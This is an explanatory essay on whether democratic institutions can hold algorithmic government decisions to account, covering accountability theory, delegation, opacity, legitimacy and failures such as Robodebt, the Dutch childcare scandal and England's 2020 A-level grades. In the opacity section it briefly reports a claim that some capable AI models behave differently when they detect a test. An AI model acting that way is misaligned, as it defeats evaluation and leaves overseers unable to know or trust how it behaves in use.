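# Can democratic institutions keep pace with algorithmic decision-making? Oversight, legitimacy and the appeal of charismatic leaders

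## What does it mean to hold a decision system to account?

Algorithmic decision-making is the use of software to make decisions about people, or to prepare decisions that an official then signs. Governments use it to award benefits, sort visa applications and direct police patrols, and banks and insurers use it to decide who gets a loan or a policy. Much of it is mundane. Meijer and Grimmelikhuijsen's *Responsible and accountable algorithmization* lists software that predicts reoffending alongside software that makes rubbish collection more efficient.

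In a democracy, officials owe the people they govern an account of how they use their power. Voters can remove a government, legislatures can question ministers, courts can overturn decisions and auditors can inspect the books. These checks all depend on someone being able to find out why a decision was made. Software can make that harder when its reasoning is too complex to follow or its vendor will not reveal how it works. Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from scholars of the European Union, who were describing a distant and complicated system of rule well before governments used AI models.

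### From fixed rules to AI agents

The simplest decision systems apply a rule that a person wrote down. In Worcestershire, England, residents qualify for an older person's bus pass when they reach state pension age. The county council's *Older person bus pass* page lists the evidence they must send: a photograph, proof of age such as a passport or birth certificate, and proof of an address in the county. A program could decide each application by checking one date and one address. A rejected applicant could read the rule, see which test she had failed and send a better document. A benefit code with thousands of interlocking provisions can be too complex for most readers to follow, but every step in it can still be traced to a rule that somebody wrote.

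Tax fraud is harder to put into a rule, because nobody can list in advance every form a dishonest return can take. Tax departments therefore use algorithms to look for it, commonly by learning a risk score from past cases. The software compares returns that inspectors found fraudulent with returns they found clean, identifies which combinations of features went with fraud, and scores each new return. A return with a high score resembles earlier fraudulent ones, but the taxpayer may not have cheated. An official still has to choose the score above which an inspector opens the file, and that choice determines how many honest taxpayers are investigated.

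AI agents are programs, built on AI models, that carry out a task in several steps without a person directing each step. America.gov, a portal the US government launched in September 2026 with Google as its technology partner, draws on more than 29,000 official sources to answer questions about benefits and eligibility, but it cannot yet file an application, according to The News International's *US launches America.gov, an AI chatbot for navigating federal services* (2026). It falls just short of being an agent because citizens must still act on its answers themselves. An agent in an unemployment office might read a claim, ask the former employer for a missing wage record, compare the two and enter a payment or a refusal. PYMNTS's *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026) describes US states using AI to process unemployment claims, court cases and permits, which is much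 less than letting an agent make the final decision.

Citizens have AI agents too, so software may both write the submissions an agency receives and help process them. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, collected 84 possible cases across 11 jurisdictions in which cheap AI-written text may have caused a surge of applications, complaints or lawsuits. They report that some German social courts attributed a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 largely to AI-generated claims.

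An overseer has to inspect different things along this range. For the bus pass, they read the text of the rule. For the tax score, they examine the past cases, the threshold and the rate of false alarms, since no single sentence explains any one result. For an agent, they need a record of what the program did, in what order and with whose permission.

### Accountability in three parts

A narrow definition of accountability is the most useful here. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), complained that the word had become "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed to reserve it for a specific social relation between an actor and a forum. The actor is a person or organisation that has done something, and the forum is whoever the actor must answer to, such as a parliament, a court, an audit office or a superior.

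The relation has three parts. First, the actor must inform the forum about its conduct and, if something has gone wrong, explain and justify that conduct. Second, the forum must be able to question the actor and dispute whether the information is adequate or the conduct proper. Third, the forum passes judgement, and the actor may face consequences, ranging from fines and prosecution to a minister's resignation or a difficult television appearance. Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, because that possibility distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information. The forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman, who investigates citizens' complaints, often cannot punish anyone but can report to a parliament that can.

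This definition excludes transparency, public consultation and control, which people commonly call accountability. An agency that publishes its source code has supplied information, but if no forum is responsible for examining the code and asking about it, the agency has not yet given an account to anybody. Public consultation happens before a decision, whereas accountability comes after. Control is a wider idea that includes orders, budgets and laws. An engineer who can switch off a faulty system controls it, even if nobody ever explains the fault to the people it harmed.

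The definition also excludes software as an actor, because a program has no obligations and cannot resign or pay a fine. Strictly speaking, then, holding a decision system to account means holding to account the people and organisations that commissioned, built and ran it. The system is a source of evidence about what they did.

Finding the right people to hold to account is hard even without software. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. So many people handle a policy that an outsider struggles to establish who contributed what. A forum can respond in four ways. It can hold the whole organisation liable, or blame the person at the top for everyone below. It can pick any member to answer for the collective, which rarely seems fair. Or it can judge individuals by what each of them did. Bovens considers this last option the most morally adequate, but it also needs the most information.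 In the tax office, the forum would have to know who selected the past cases, who set the threshold, who ignored the complaints and who merely pressed the button.

### One benefit decision, link by link

Suppose a man in a country with a parliamentary government loses his job and claims unemployment benefit. Two weeks later, he learns by letter that his payment is on hold while the agency checks his claim. A private company's software gave the claim a high fraud score, and the agency stops every claim above a certain score. The authority behind that letter comes from voters, through a series of handovers that political scientists call the chain of delegation.

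Voters can exercise control by choosing legislators only if they know that the government scores benefit claims, roughly what happens to people with high scores, and which parties supported the scheme. They do not need to understand the statistics.

The legislature sets in law who is entitled to a benefit and leaves a minister to carry out that law. To control the minister, legislators must know which decisions the department has handed to software and under what legal power. They must also know how often the software stops a payment that was due and how long the claimant then waits.

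Ministers rarely run benefit offices, so the minister relies on an agency. The minister has to know where the agency set the threshold and why, what staff do when they disagree with a score, and what complaints and appeals show. Most of this information can only come from the agency, which gives its managers some reason to withhold bad news.

Managers at the agency that bought the software must know which past cases the vendor trained it on, what the score predicts, how well it works on their own claimants, and what changes with each update. Predicting whether someone was investigated is very different from predicting whether they committed fraud. Civil servants take orders from a minister, but a vendor owes the agency only what the contract says, and can decline to answer questions about training data if the contract gives the agency no right to ask them.

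Accountability runs along the same links in the opposite direction. The vendor answers to the agency, the agency to the minister, the minister to the legislature, and legislators to voters at the next election. Everyone in the middle is both a forum that holds the link below to account and an actor that answers to the link above. The amount of detail shrinks on the way up, as it should, but a minister cannot tell the legislature what the agency never learned from its vendor.

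The vendor fits awkwardly into the standard account of delegation. *Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies* (2003), a comparative study of 17 West European countries edited by the political scientist Kaare Strøm and colleagues, follows four stages of delegation: from voters to representatives, from parliament to the prime minister and cabinet, within the cabinet, and from ministers to civil servants. Civil servants are the last link in that chain, and buying scoring software adds the vendor as another link, outside the state.

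Economists describe two ways that delegating to an agent, meaning any person or thing that acts on another's behalf, can fail. Adverse selection means choosing the wrong agent because its true qualities were hidden. Moral hazard means that the agent, once chosen, slackens or pursues its own ends because nobody can watch it closely. A government agency faces adverse selection when it picks a vendor on the strength of a sales demonstration, and moral hazard when the vendor later changes the model without telling anyone. Strøm (2000), in an earlier article also called *Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies*, argued that parliamentary government may handle adverse selection well but moral hazard less reliably. He also counted ineffective accountability and a lack of transparency among its weaknesses. Parliamentary delegation had these problems before it involved software,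 so a fair test of algorithmic decision-making compares it with that record, not with an ideal.

The claimant can appeal to a court without waiting for an election, and the court will ask whether the agency had the legal power to stop his payment. An audit office may ask whether the software was worth its price, and an ombudsman whether the agency treated him decently. None of these forums delegated power to the agency, so they stand outside the chain of delegation, but they may uncover problems a minister did not want to find. An agency answers to several forums at once, each with its own standards, and may satisfy one while failing another, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes.

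### Two kinds of opacity

The person asking may fail to get an answer at any link in the chain, and the remedy depends on why. Technical opacity means that a system's reasoning is too complex for people to follow, even with full access to it. A large AI model computes its output from billions of numbers, and reading them does not show why a payment was stopped. Deliberate opacity means that the operator or vendor withholds information it has, for example as a trade secret or for security reasons.

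Burrell's *How the machine thinks* distinguishes three forms of opacity: corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and the opacity that arises from the character and scale of machine learning. Technical illiteracy is a shortage of skill in the audience. A legislative committee may hold complete documentation for a modest statistical model and have no member or adviser able to read it. Hiring a statistician would solve that problem, but it would not make the billions of numbers in a large machine-learning model understandable.

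COMPAS, a commercial program used in American criminal courts, is a clear case of deliberate opacity. It estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend from their criminal history and other details, and some judges see the score at sentencing. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, tested the arrangement against Bovens's three parts. Trade-secret claims block the information, although anyone with statistical training could assess the method if the company disclosed it. Debate is weak because neither the developer nor the jurisdiction has to justify errors before an established forum. Consequences exist in part, since several jurisdictions have restricted or withdrawn such tools. Rost rated the arrangement's accountability as "strained", which is one analyst's judgement on a four-point scale. But the breakdown shows that an order to disclose would repair only the first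 part, and a forum would still need to be given the job of questioning the developer and the jurisdiction.

Rost argues that disclosure is less useful for the most capable AI models. Some of them behave differently when they detect a test, so an overseer with full access to the model and its training records may still not know how it will behave in use. The two kinds of opacity can also occur together. A vendor may keep secret a model that nobody can interpret, and a court that forces the vendor to disclose it will then discover the technical problem.

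### Legitimacy, and the belief in it

Accountability matters partly because it bears on legitimacy, which makes the exercise of power over people rightful. Legitimacy is a weaker requirement than justice. The philosopher John Rawls held that institutions can be legitimate and still unjust. The man whose payment was stopped, for example, may think the benefit is far too low but accept that the agency had the right to set it.

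Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that power over them is rightful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) traces this descriptive sense to the sociologist Max Weber, who asked what makes people willing to obey and found three sources: long tradition, trust in legality, and faith in a ruler's personal qualities (charisma). Surveys and experiments can measure such beliefs but cannot establish whether they are right. People who have never heard of a scoring system's errors may be content with it even though it breaks the law, and the public may distrust a system that treats claimants better than the clerks did.

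Political scientists also sort legitimacy by its source. Fritz Scharpf introduced the distinction between input legitimacy, which comes from citizens' participation and the government's responsiveness to it, and output legitimacy, which comes from policies that solve the problems they address. The pair echoes Abraham Lincoln's government by the people and for the people. *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (Schmidt, 2013) added throughput legitimacy, which depends on whether the process between input and output is efficient, accountable, transparent and open to the people it affects. Accountability in Bovens's sense is therefore one part of throughput legitimacy.

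In the unemployment case, input legitimacy depends on whether elected representatives approved the scoring of claims. Output legitimacy depends on whether the scheme catches fraud and pays honest claimants on time. Throughput legitimacy depends on what happens after the letter arrives, including whether anyone at the agency can give the man a reason and correct a mistake. *Legitimacy of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Grimmelikhuijsen and Meijer, 2022) finds that government algorithms challenge all three.

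Scholars often suppose that good results can make up for thin participation, or the reverse. Schmidt and Wood (2019) argue in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy* that throughput works differently, because even an excellent procedure cannot compensate for bad results or for citizens who had no say, while a bad procedure can cast doubt on both results and participation. On this view, an agency with a popular mandate and a good record against fraud could still lose its standing over letters that nobody can explain.

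A state that decides in this way faces two problems. The first is that each link in the chain controls the next through what it can find out, so complexity or secrecy may break the chain. Government may then drift towards what some theorists call algocracy, in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in decisions. The second is that people who can no longer tell which official, minister or contractor stopped a payment may turn to a single visible leader who promises to take charge in person. Can such a leader provide the control that the chain was supposed to provide?

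## What happened when automated government decisions went wrong?

Governments in Australia, the Netherlands, England and several American states have used software or fixed formulas to make decisions about large numbers of people, and many of those decisions were wrong. Australia demanded repayment of welfare debts that did not exist. The Dutch tax office treated parents as fraudsters over small errors in their childcare claims. England's exam regulator used a statistical model to set grades when exams were cancelled, and Arkansas used a program to set the hours of care that disabled people received. The English government reversed its decision four days after it published the results, while the Dutch government took more than six years from the first internal warning to do the same.

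### Australia's Robodebt scheme

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used an automated system, which the public came to call Robodebt, to find people it had overpaid in benefits. Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office only had records of what an employer had paid over a longer period, often a year. The system divided that sum evenly among the fortnights in the period and compared the result with what the person had declared.

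Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lost her job and claimed benefit for the second half, correctly declaring that she earned nothing. If her employer had reported the wages as covering the whole year, the system would spread them over 26 fortnights at A$1,000 each. It would record A$1,000 of undeclared income in each of the 13 fortnights when she had none, and bill her for the benefit she had received.

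Officials had compared the two sets of records for years before Robodebt. According to the royal commission's overview, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), staff used to pick out about 20,000 files a year with large mismatches. An officer then read the file, spoke to the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Robodebt dropped most of that work and left recipients to prove the average wrong, sometimes with payslips five years old, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. The department's letters left out the compliance team's telephone number to push people online, and its debt notices did not explain the calculation. By late January 2017, 76% of the people who had gone through the online system, 99,404 in all, had debts based on averaging.

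Australia's Robodebt scheme raised at least A$1.763 billion in unlawful debts against about 433,000 people, according to Beach (2026) in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the Federal Court judgment that approved the latest compensation. The government collected about A$751 million of this from about 381,000 people. The scheme was supposed to save A$4.7 billion, but it saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million to run, according to AAP's *Robodebt royal commission report to be handed down*.

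Lawyers inside the Department of Social Services gave the first warning in late 2014, before the scheme began. They advised that averaging might conflict with the law, which required actual fortnightly income. The proposal that reached Cabinet a few months later did not mention averaging and stated that the method of assessing income would stay the same. Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, had seen the earlier warning. The royal commission found that he allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the warning was missing from the proposal.

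Public complaints followed in December 2016, when the system was sending out 20,000 notices a week. Newspapers reported plainly wrong debts, and the main council of welfare charities wrote to the minister to explain the error. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor on the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, first ruled on a Robodebt case, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. He and other members set debts aside because an average could not prove what anyone had earned in a given fortnight.

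The department complied with such rulings one at a time, looking for other evidence about the person who had appealed while it went on averaging everyone else's income. It could do this quietly because the tribunal did not publish first-level decisions. In 2019 a recipient named Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court, and the department recalculated it to zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on the method.

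The Commonwealth Ombudsman did look at the whole system, but he relied on what officials told him. His April 2017 report concluded that the system's rules reflected the law, and ministers quoted it to critics for the next two years. In Bovens's terms, the forum (the Ombudsman) failed at the first step because the actor (the department) had corrupted the information. A private law firm also concluded in draft advice in 2018 that averaging was unlawful, but the department never asked for a final version. A second Federal Court case, brought by a recipient named Amato, and an opinion from the government's own Solicitor-General finally ended the practice in November 2019.

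Redress has taken longer than the scheme lasted. The government refunded the money it had collected and paid A$112 million under a first class-action settlement. The royal commission then published thousands of documents, many of them new to the claimants' lawyers, who reopened the case. In June 2026 Beach approved a further A$475 million in compensation, calling the scheme "an abrogation of ministerial responsibility and competent oversight". People who had repaid an unlawful debt can generally take A$1,750 without proving loss. Those who want an individual assessment must wait until at least mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after someone close to them died, if a Robodebt contributed to the death.

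Few individuals have faced consequences. The royal commission referred five officials and Morrison to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), as Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* explains. NACC's *Operation Myrtleford*, published in March 2026, found serious corrupt conduct by two of the officials. One had deliberately misled another department while it prepared the Cabinet submission, and the other had deliberately misled the Ombudsman. NACC cleared Morrison and the other three. It did not refer anyone to prosecutors, because the key admissions made during its investigation could not be used in a criminal trial and the admissible evidence was too weak. SBS reported that a separate inquiry found 12 public servants, including two former heads of the department, had breached their code of conduct.

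The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) also recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. Almost three years later, Kate Chaney's *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026), a statement by an independent member of parliament, still called for stronger regulation.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal and SyRI

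The Dutch tax office pays parents an allowance towards the cost of childcare. According to NL Times (2020), from 2012 it treated parents as fraudsters if they had filled in a document incorrectly or paid too little of their own share of the bill. Under what officials called the all-or-nothing approach, a parent could lose the whole allowance over an error. Someone who had received €10,000 and could not show that she had paid the last €200 of her own contribution might have to return all of it.

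Two other practices made this worse. The office pursued parents in groups, such as all the customers of a suspect childcare agency, and accepted the risk of catching law-abiding people. It also labelled some parents as having acted with malice or gross negligence, which barred them from repaying in instalments.

Software mattered less in the Netherlands than in Australia. The Dutch tax office used a risk-scoring model to select claims for officials to check, with nationality as one factor. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reported that the office admitted giving 11,000 people extra scrutiny because they had dual nationality. The Dutch data protection authority found the use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and fined the office €2.75 million in 2021. But a rigid law, the office's own officials and the courts determined how much each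 selected family lost, so even a perfectly fair model would have subjected a different set of parents to the same treatment.

*Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the Dutch House of Representatives' inquiry report, traces the first warnings to August 2013, when officials at the social affairs ministry called full repayment a harsh penalty for parents who did not know the rules. Four years later, the National Ombudsman reported on several hundred families whose payments the tax office had stopped. Ministries treated that as an isolated affair they had already dealt with. Parliament repeatedly received incomplete, inaccurate or late information.

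Parents who went to court did little better, because judges upheld the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019. Bart Jan van Ettekoven, who chaired the judicial division of the Council of State, which heard final appeals, later told members of parliament that the tax office had always promised payment arrangements but had not followed its guidelines. "We should have asked deeper questions," he said, as NL Times' *Dutch gov't severely criticized in parliamentary hearings on benefits scandal* (2023) reported. The inquiry also blamed legislators for passing a law with no exception for hardship. A second inquiry in 2024 concluded that all three branches of government had been blind to the injustice, according to the Dutch House of Representatives' *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service Provision*.

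A minister resigned in 2019, and the whole government followed in January 2021. Mark Rutte, the prime minister, won the election two months later and led the next government.

By the end of 2025 the state had recognised 43,753 people as victims and spent about €6.9 billion on the recovery operation, according to the finance ministry's replies in the Dutch House of Representatives' *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026). Recognised parents receive at least €30,000, and the average after a full assessment is about €40,400. These sums are far larger than Australia's fixed payments, but the recovery operation has repeated some of the old problems. A quick first check rejected 14,805 parents whom the full assessment later accepted, about a third of all recognised victims. Judges had set the recovery agency 17,937 deadlines for deciding cases, and it had missed 14,083 of them. The government hopes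 to finish paying parents by the end of 2027.

Money cannot undo all of the damage. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) reports that courts removed 3,104 children from affected families, but another of the outlet's reports that month put the number at just over 1,600. Neither figure counts only the removals that the benefit debts caused.

A separate Dutch program, SyRI (System Risk Indication), combined tax, housing, benefit and other personal records held by different public bodies to flag people who might be committing fraud. Local authorities used it in poorer neighbourhoods. A coalition of civil-rights groups, a trade union federation and two well-known writers sued the state in 2018. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights.

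The state had deliberately kept the system opaque by refusing to disclose the risk model or the indicators it used. The court held that a law permitting such wide use of personal data had to provide enough transparency for someone to check the system, and that this law did not. It did not need to find an error in the model to reach that conclusion. The government accepted the ruling. The case shows that a court can stop a secret system without many people first proving that it harmed them, provided that the law lets organisations sue on the public's behalf.

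### England's 2020 A-level grades

A-levels are the exams that most English pupils take at 18 to compete for university places. When the government cancelled them during the pandemic, the exam regulator, Ofqual, asked teachers to estimate each pupil's grade and rank the pupils in each subject. Teachers' estimates tend to be generous, so Ofqual used a model to keep national results close to those of earlier years.

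For a large class, the model started from the distribution of grades that pupils at the same school had achieved in that subject over the previous three years. It adjusted this distribution for how well the current pupils had done in earlier exams, then assigned grades in rank order. If the distribution allowed two A grades in a class of 20, the two highest-ranked pupils received them. An exceptional pupil at a school with a weak record could therefore receive a grade that reflected earlier pupils' results. Very small classes had too little data for the model, so their pupils received the grades their teachers had estimated. Private schools had more of these classes and gained from the exception.

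Results came out on 13 August 2020. About 39% of grades, some 280,000, were lower than the teachers' estimates. Many of those estimates were probably too high, so the figure does not measure the number of mistakes, but nobody could say which of the lowered grades were wrong. Pupils protested outside the education ministry, and headteachers and members of the governing party also complained. On 17 August the government gave every pupil the higher of the teacher's estimate and the calculated grade.

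Members of parliament had seen the risk in July, when the House of Commons Education Committee urged Ofqual to publish its model in time for outsiders to examine it. Ofqual released the full technical report on results day, too late for anyone to propose fixes. The reversal restored thousands of university offers, but the share of top grades rose from about a quarter in 2019 to well over a third, and universities had to find room for the extra students. Ofqual's chief regulator resigned within two weeks and the prime minister removed the education ministry's most senior official, but the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, kept his job for another year.

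### Benefit software in American states

In 2016 Arkansas stopped relying on nurses to judge how much help disabled residents needed at home and bought software to do it. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021) reports that the program cut the care hours of an amputee because he had no "foot problems", and that some severely disabled people spent hours alone without food, medicine or access to a toilet. It also reports that nearly half of recipients, presumably of home care, were left worse off.

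The residents' legal aid lawyer questioned the state and its suppliers in federal court. Officials admitted that they did not know how the system worked. They and their partners also conceded that they had missed the errors the residents had found and often lacked the expertise to find them. The court barred the state from using the system. Litigation continued in the state courts until a judge struck down the underlying rule in 2018.

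Calo and Citron describe Arkansas as one of several such failures in American states. In Colorado, programmers turned benefits law into more than 900 rules that the public had no chance to comment on. Some of the rules were wrong, and the system ended breast cancer patients' health cover by applying income limits that no law contained. Idaho bought a budgeting tool that cut disabled people's care hours without a meaningful explanation, and this was also challenged in court. When Calo and Citron wrote, New York was still using the algorithm that the Arkansas residents had fought. A court's order binds only the parties to the case, so another state can keep using the same software until someone there has the money and a lawyer to bring a new case.

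In Calo and Citron's account, American legislatures delegate power to agencies because the world is complicated, and agencies can build up expertise and respond flexibly to new circumstances. They argue that an agency gives up both qualities when it buys a system it does not understand and uses it to decide individual cases, which weakens the argument for trusting the agency with that power. They suggest that agencies adopt a tool only where it adds to their expertise and flexibility, but they do not want to abolish agencies or ban software.

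The argument fits Arkansas very well. It fits Robodebt less well, because Australian officials already had the relevant expertise. Their lawyers identified the flaw, but other officials hid it and misled the Ombudsman. Training or better technical staff might have helped the Arkansas agency, but would have done little to prevent that concealment in Australia.

### How long correction took

Times in the table run from the first known warning, except for SyRI, where they run from the lawsuit. People inside or close to government often saw the problem well before the public did.

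| Case | People affected | First known warning | Time to correction | What forced it | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | About 433,000 with unlawful debts | Department lawyers, late 2014 | About 5 years | Federal Court cases | Two corruption findings, 12 public servants in breach of their code of conduct, no referral to prosecutors |
| Dutch childcare benefits | 43,753 recognised victims | Ministry officials, August 2013 | About 6 years | Ombudsman, press, parliament and a change of view by judges | Government fell, prime minister returned |
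| SyRI | Unknown | Campaigners, who sued in 2018 | About 2 years | A district court | State lost the case |
| A-level grades | About 280,000 lowered grades | Parliamentary committee, July 2020 | About 5 weeks, or 4 days from results | Public protest | Regulator's head and a senior official left, minister stayed |
| Arkansas home care | Nearly half of recipients | Residents and their lawyer, 2016 | Under 1 year to a first ruling, about 2 in all | Federal and state courts | Officials had to admit ignorance in court |

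One reading of this record is that democracy worked. Institutions outside the responsible agency brought about every correction, lawfully and often against the wishes of a sitting government. Australia's royal commission obtained more than 958,000 government documents. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* notes that the commission existed because the Labor opposition had promised it before winning the 2022 election. A state that could not correct itself would probably not have produced the evidence used in this comparison.

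The other reading is that correction came too late, and mainly where victims were numerous or articulate. The dates support the first part of that claim. The royal commission considered that Robodebt's unfairness and probable illegality became apparent at the start of 2017, but the scheme ran for almost three more years. The treatment of the Dutch parents did not change for two years after the Ombudsman's report.

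How quickly a failure ends seems to depend mostly on whether victims can find one another or someone with legal powers takes up their case. The number of victims does not explain the differences, since Robodebt had many more than the Arkansas program and lasted longer. The A-level pupils all received their results on the same morning, and by the afternoon they could see that others had the same complaint. Their schools and parents also knew how to reach a member of parliament. Robodebt letters arrived separately over several years, and each recipient might reasonably have supposed that the mistake was her own. Disabled people in Arkansas had little political influence, but they had a capable lawyer and a judge who could make officials answer questions.

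How hard it is for a government to back down may matter as much. England's government already had the teachers' estimates and could substitute them over a weekend, while Australia's had included billions of dollars of expected savings in its budget. Both explanations fit, and there are too few cases to tell them apart. The cases are also unrepresentative, because faulty systems that nobody has exposed do not appear in court judgments or parliamentary reports, so the true record of correction is probably worse than this one. On balance, the second reading is closer to the evidence if "numerous or articulate" is replaced with "organised or represented".

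### How little technology it took

Governments can lose track of why they are harming people, or conceal it, without any advanced technology. Robodebt relied mainly on division. The A-level model ranked pupils and matched them to an earlier pattern of grades, which a patient teacher could have done on paper for one class. Colorado's system applied written rules, some of which contained errors. Only the Dutch risk-scoring models came close to what people now mean by AI, and the harshest part of the childcare scandal came from an interpretation of a statute.

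More capable systems could make such failures worse or less common. Carney called the flaw in Robodebt "a simple issue", and anyone with a year's payslips could check for it with a calculator. A claimant given a high fraud score by a large learned model has no similar way to check it, so the first warning of a flaw might come much later. But software able to read bank statements and payslips might have worked out people's real income each fortnight and never sent most of the letters. The department would still have needed someone willing to tell a minister that the expected savings were not there.

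## Is a decision that nobody can explain still legitimate?

Robodebt was inaccurate and unlawful, so it can be condemned without a theory of legitimacy. A harder case is a system that is right more often than the officials it replaced, but whose individual decisions nobody can explain. If good results are enough to make power legitimate, then this system is legitimate. Several philosophers think legitimacy requires something more, though they disagree about what.

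Critics of automated decisions often invoke legitimacy without engaging with the political philosophy on it, as *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) argues. John Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) is an exception, and later writers keep responding to it.

### From rule by the knowledgeable to rule by algorithm

Danaher models his argument on one by the political philosopher David Estlund about epistocracy, which means rule by people who know more than everyone else. Estlund set the argument out in order to resist its conclusion. It runs as follows:

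1. Some outcomes of public decisions are better than others, whatever procedure produced them, and a procedure's legitimacy depends on whether it reaches the better ones.
2. In any society, some people are better than others at recognising those outcomes.
3. If such people exist, procedures are more likely to be legitimate when those people hold all or most of the authority.
4. Therefore, decision-making is more likely to be legitimate when a knowledgeable elite holds the authority.

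If economists can predict much better than voters which pension rules will keep old people out of poverty, anyone who judges procedures only by their results will struggle to explain why voters should have a say in pensions. Estlund argues that authority also needs a justification that the people under it can accept, for reasons they can find out and understand. Experts may fail that test because they know more than they can put into words or cannot make their reasoning clear to the public. People may also go on deferring to them long after everyone has forgotten why.

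In an epistocracy, a group holds authority because it has better knowledge. That knowledge may cover only one narrow kind of decision, and the group may have the advantage only for a while, so it need not be a permanent ruling class. Danaher uses this wider sense to put software in the elite's place. A tax office gives a model this kind of authority when it lets the model choose whom to audit because the model finds evaders more reliably than inspectors do.

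He calls the result algocracy and means the word neutrally. Computers have not seized power, and people may still sign every decision. But algorithms collect and organise the information on which officials act, and so shape what anyone inside or outside the office can do. His own argument continues from Estlund's:

5. Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to take part in them and understand them.
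6. Increasing reliance on algocratic systems limits how far people can do either.
7. Therefore, reliance on such systems threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher uses the word "threat" in the conclusion because he thinks that results and procedures both matter. Cruelty to witnesses would be unacceptable even though it might produce more accurate verdicts, and so would a disastrous verdict that might follow a respectful hearing. A loss of understanding is therefore a reason to object to a system, but not a decisive one.

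The claim that algorithms limit understanding rests partly on an example from Amazon's warehouses, where software assigns each item to whatever shelf has space, so unrelated products sit side by side. This arrangement wastes less space and stock than a tidy one would. The workers know its purpose, but they cannot find anything without the software's directions. Danaher fears that public administration could end up the same way through a series of individually sensible improvements.

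He separates this opacity concern from what he calls the hiddenness concern, that authorities collect and use people's data covertly and without their consent. Hiddenness is a privacy problem, which European courts and legislators were already addressing when he wrote. Opacity concerns the reasoning behind a decision, so a woman could consent to every use of her tax and housing records and still not know why a model refused her.

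Danaher argues that citizens must be able to examine and criticise the factors that make a tax model work, though not in very fine detail. Knowing only that it picks out likely evaders is not enough. Secrecy and uninterpretable models both hinder this scrutiny. Danaher adds that the layering of programs does too, because each new program is built on top of others and no single one accounts for the result.

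Binns replies in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* that this may overestimate the problem. Many decision systems use simpler models, such as decision trees, which a person can follow branch by branch, and there are promising ways to explain particular outputs of more complicated models. Danaher's sixth premise is therefore true of some systems and false of others, so it gives little reason to object to a bus-pass program but good reason to object to a fraud score computed using billions of numbers.

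### Why Danaher doubts the remedies

One response is to resist such systems by blocking or dismantling them. Danaher doubts that this is practical, because data-collecting technology is everywhere and people have stopped noticing it. He also doubts that it would be right, because revenue agencies are short of staff and an algorithm that finds more evaders raises money for public services. Procedures might also become fairer. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky has argued that automation can protect minorities from officials' unconscious bias, and that some of the unease about it may come from a majority that expects human officials to go easy on people like themselves. Danaher does not endorse this argument, since programmers can build bias into software. The Dutch tax office's use of nationality is an example. But he concludes that resistance would sacrifice real benefits, including some procedural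 ones.

The alternative is to accommodate algocracy, which means keeping the systems and restoring people's understanding in some other way. A right to human review does not help if the reviewers cannot interpret the model either. If they can, citizens still have to trust the reviewers, and the threat of epistocracy returns. Drugs or implants that improve people's thinking, which Danaher himself proposed in 2013, would not let anyone follow a calculation over billions of data points. Some enthusiasts want citizens to film and record officials, a practice known as sousveillance, but evidence of how an official behaved does not explain how a system produced a score.

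The last option is to give everyone an algorithm of their own. Danaher objects that most people could not build one and would depend on whoever did. He adds that when people and programs played chess as teams, top-ranked players could be poor partners because they second-guessed the program, so a successful partnership might just mean more deference to it. He treats a full merger of human minds with computers as speculation.

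Personal AI assistants have since become common, and an applicant can paste a refusal letter into a chatbot and ask for a draft appeal. The chatbot can help her argue her case, but it cannot explain why she was refused, because it has access only to the letter and not to the model used in the decision.

Danaher thinks some combination of review and enhancement might work, but he is not optimistic. He partly acknowledges a weakness in his account, which is that citizens of every modern state already defer to experts they cannot check, for example on interest rates and vaccines. He answers that this deference is a compromise and not something to cherish. That may be so, but every finance ministry also fails his standard, so it gives little guidance about which algorithms to reject.

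### The publicity requirement

The philosopher Seth Lazar (2022) offers a more workable standard in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*. He starts from power, which he defines as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they cannot do the same in return. Software can concentrate this power. The chief executive of the company behind COMPAS, the reoffending score used in American courts, could tell engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness and so influence bail decisions in dozens of places at once. Before such software, nobody outside the legislatures and courts could influence so many decisions.

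Lazar argues that power must meet two standards besides serving good ends. It must be procedurally legitimate, which means that it keeps to limits, follows clear rules, treats like cases alike and remains open to challenge. It must also be held by people with proper authority, because those subject to it have authorised them, typically through democratic processes. From these standards he derives the publicity requirement, under which reasonably competent members of the political community must be able to determine that power over them meets both.

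He asks the reader to imagine a state that governs well but whose citizens have no way to find out whether it follows its own rules. They could not hold anyone to account for a breach. They also would not be their rulers' equals, because such equality depends partly on people being able to tell that they have it. Authorising someone to use power in secret is like consenting to an act without knowing what it is.

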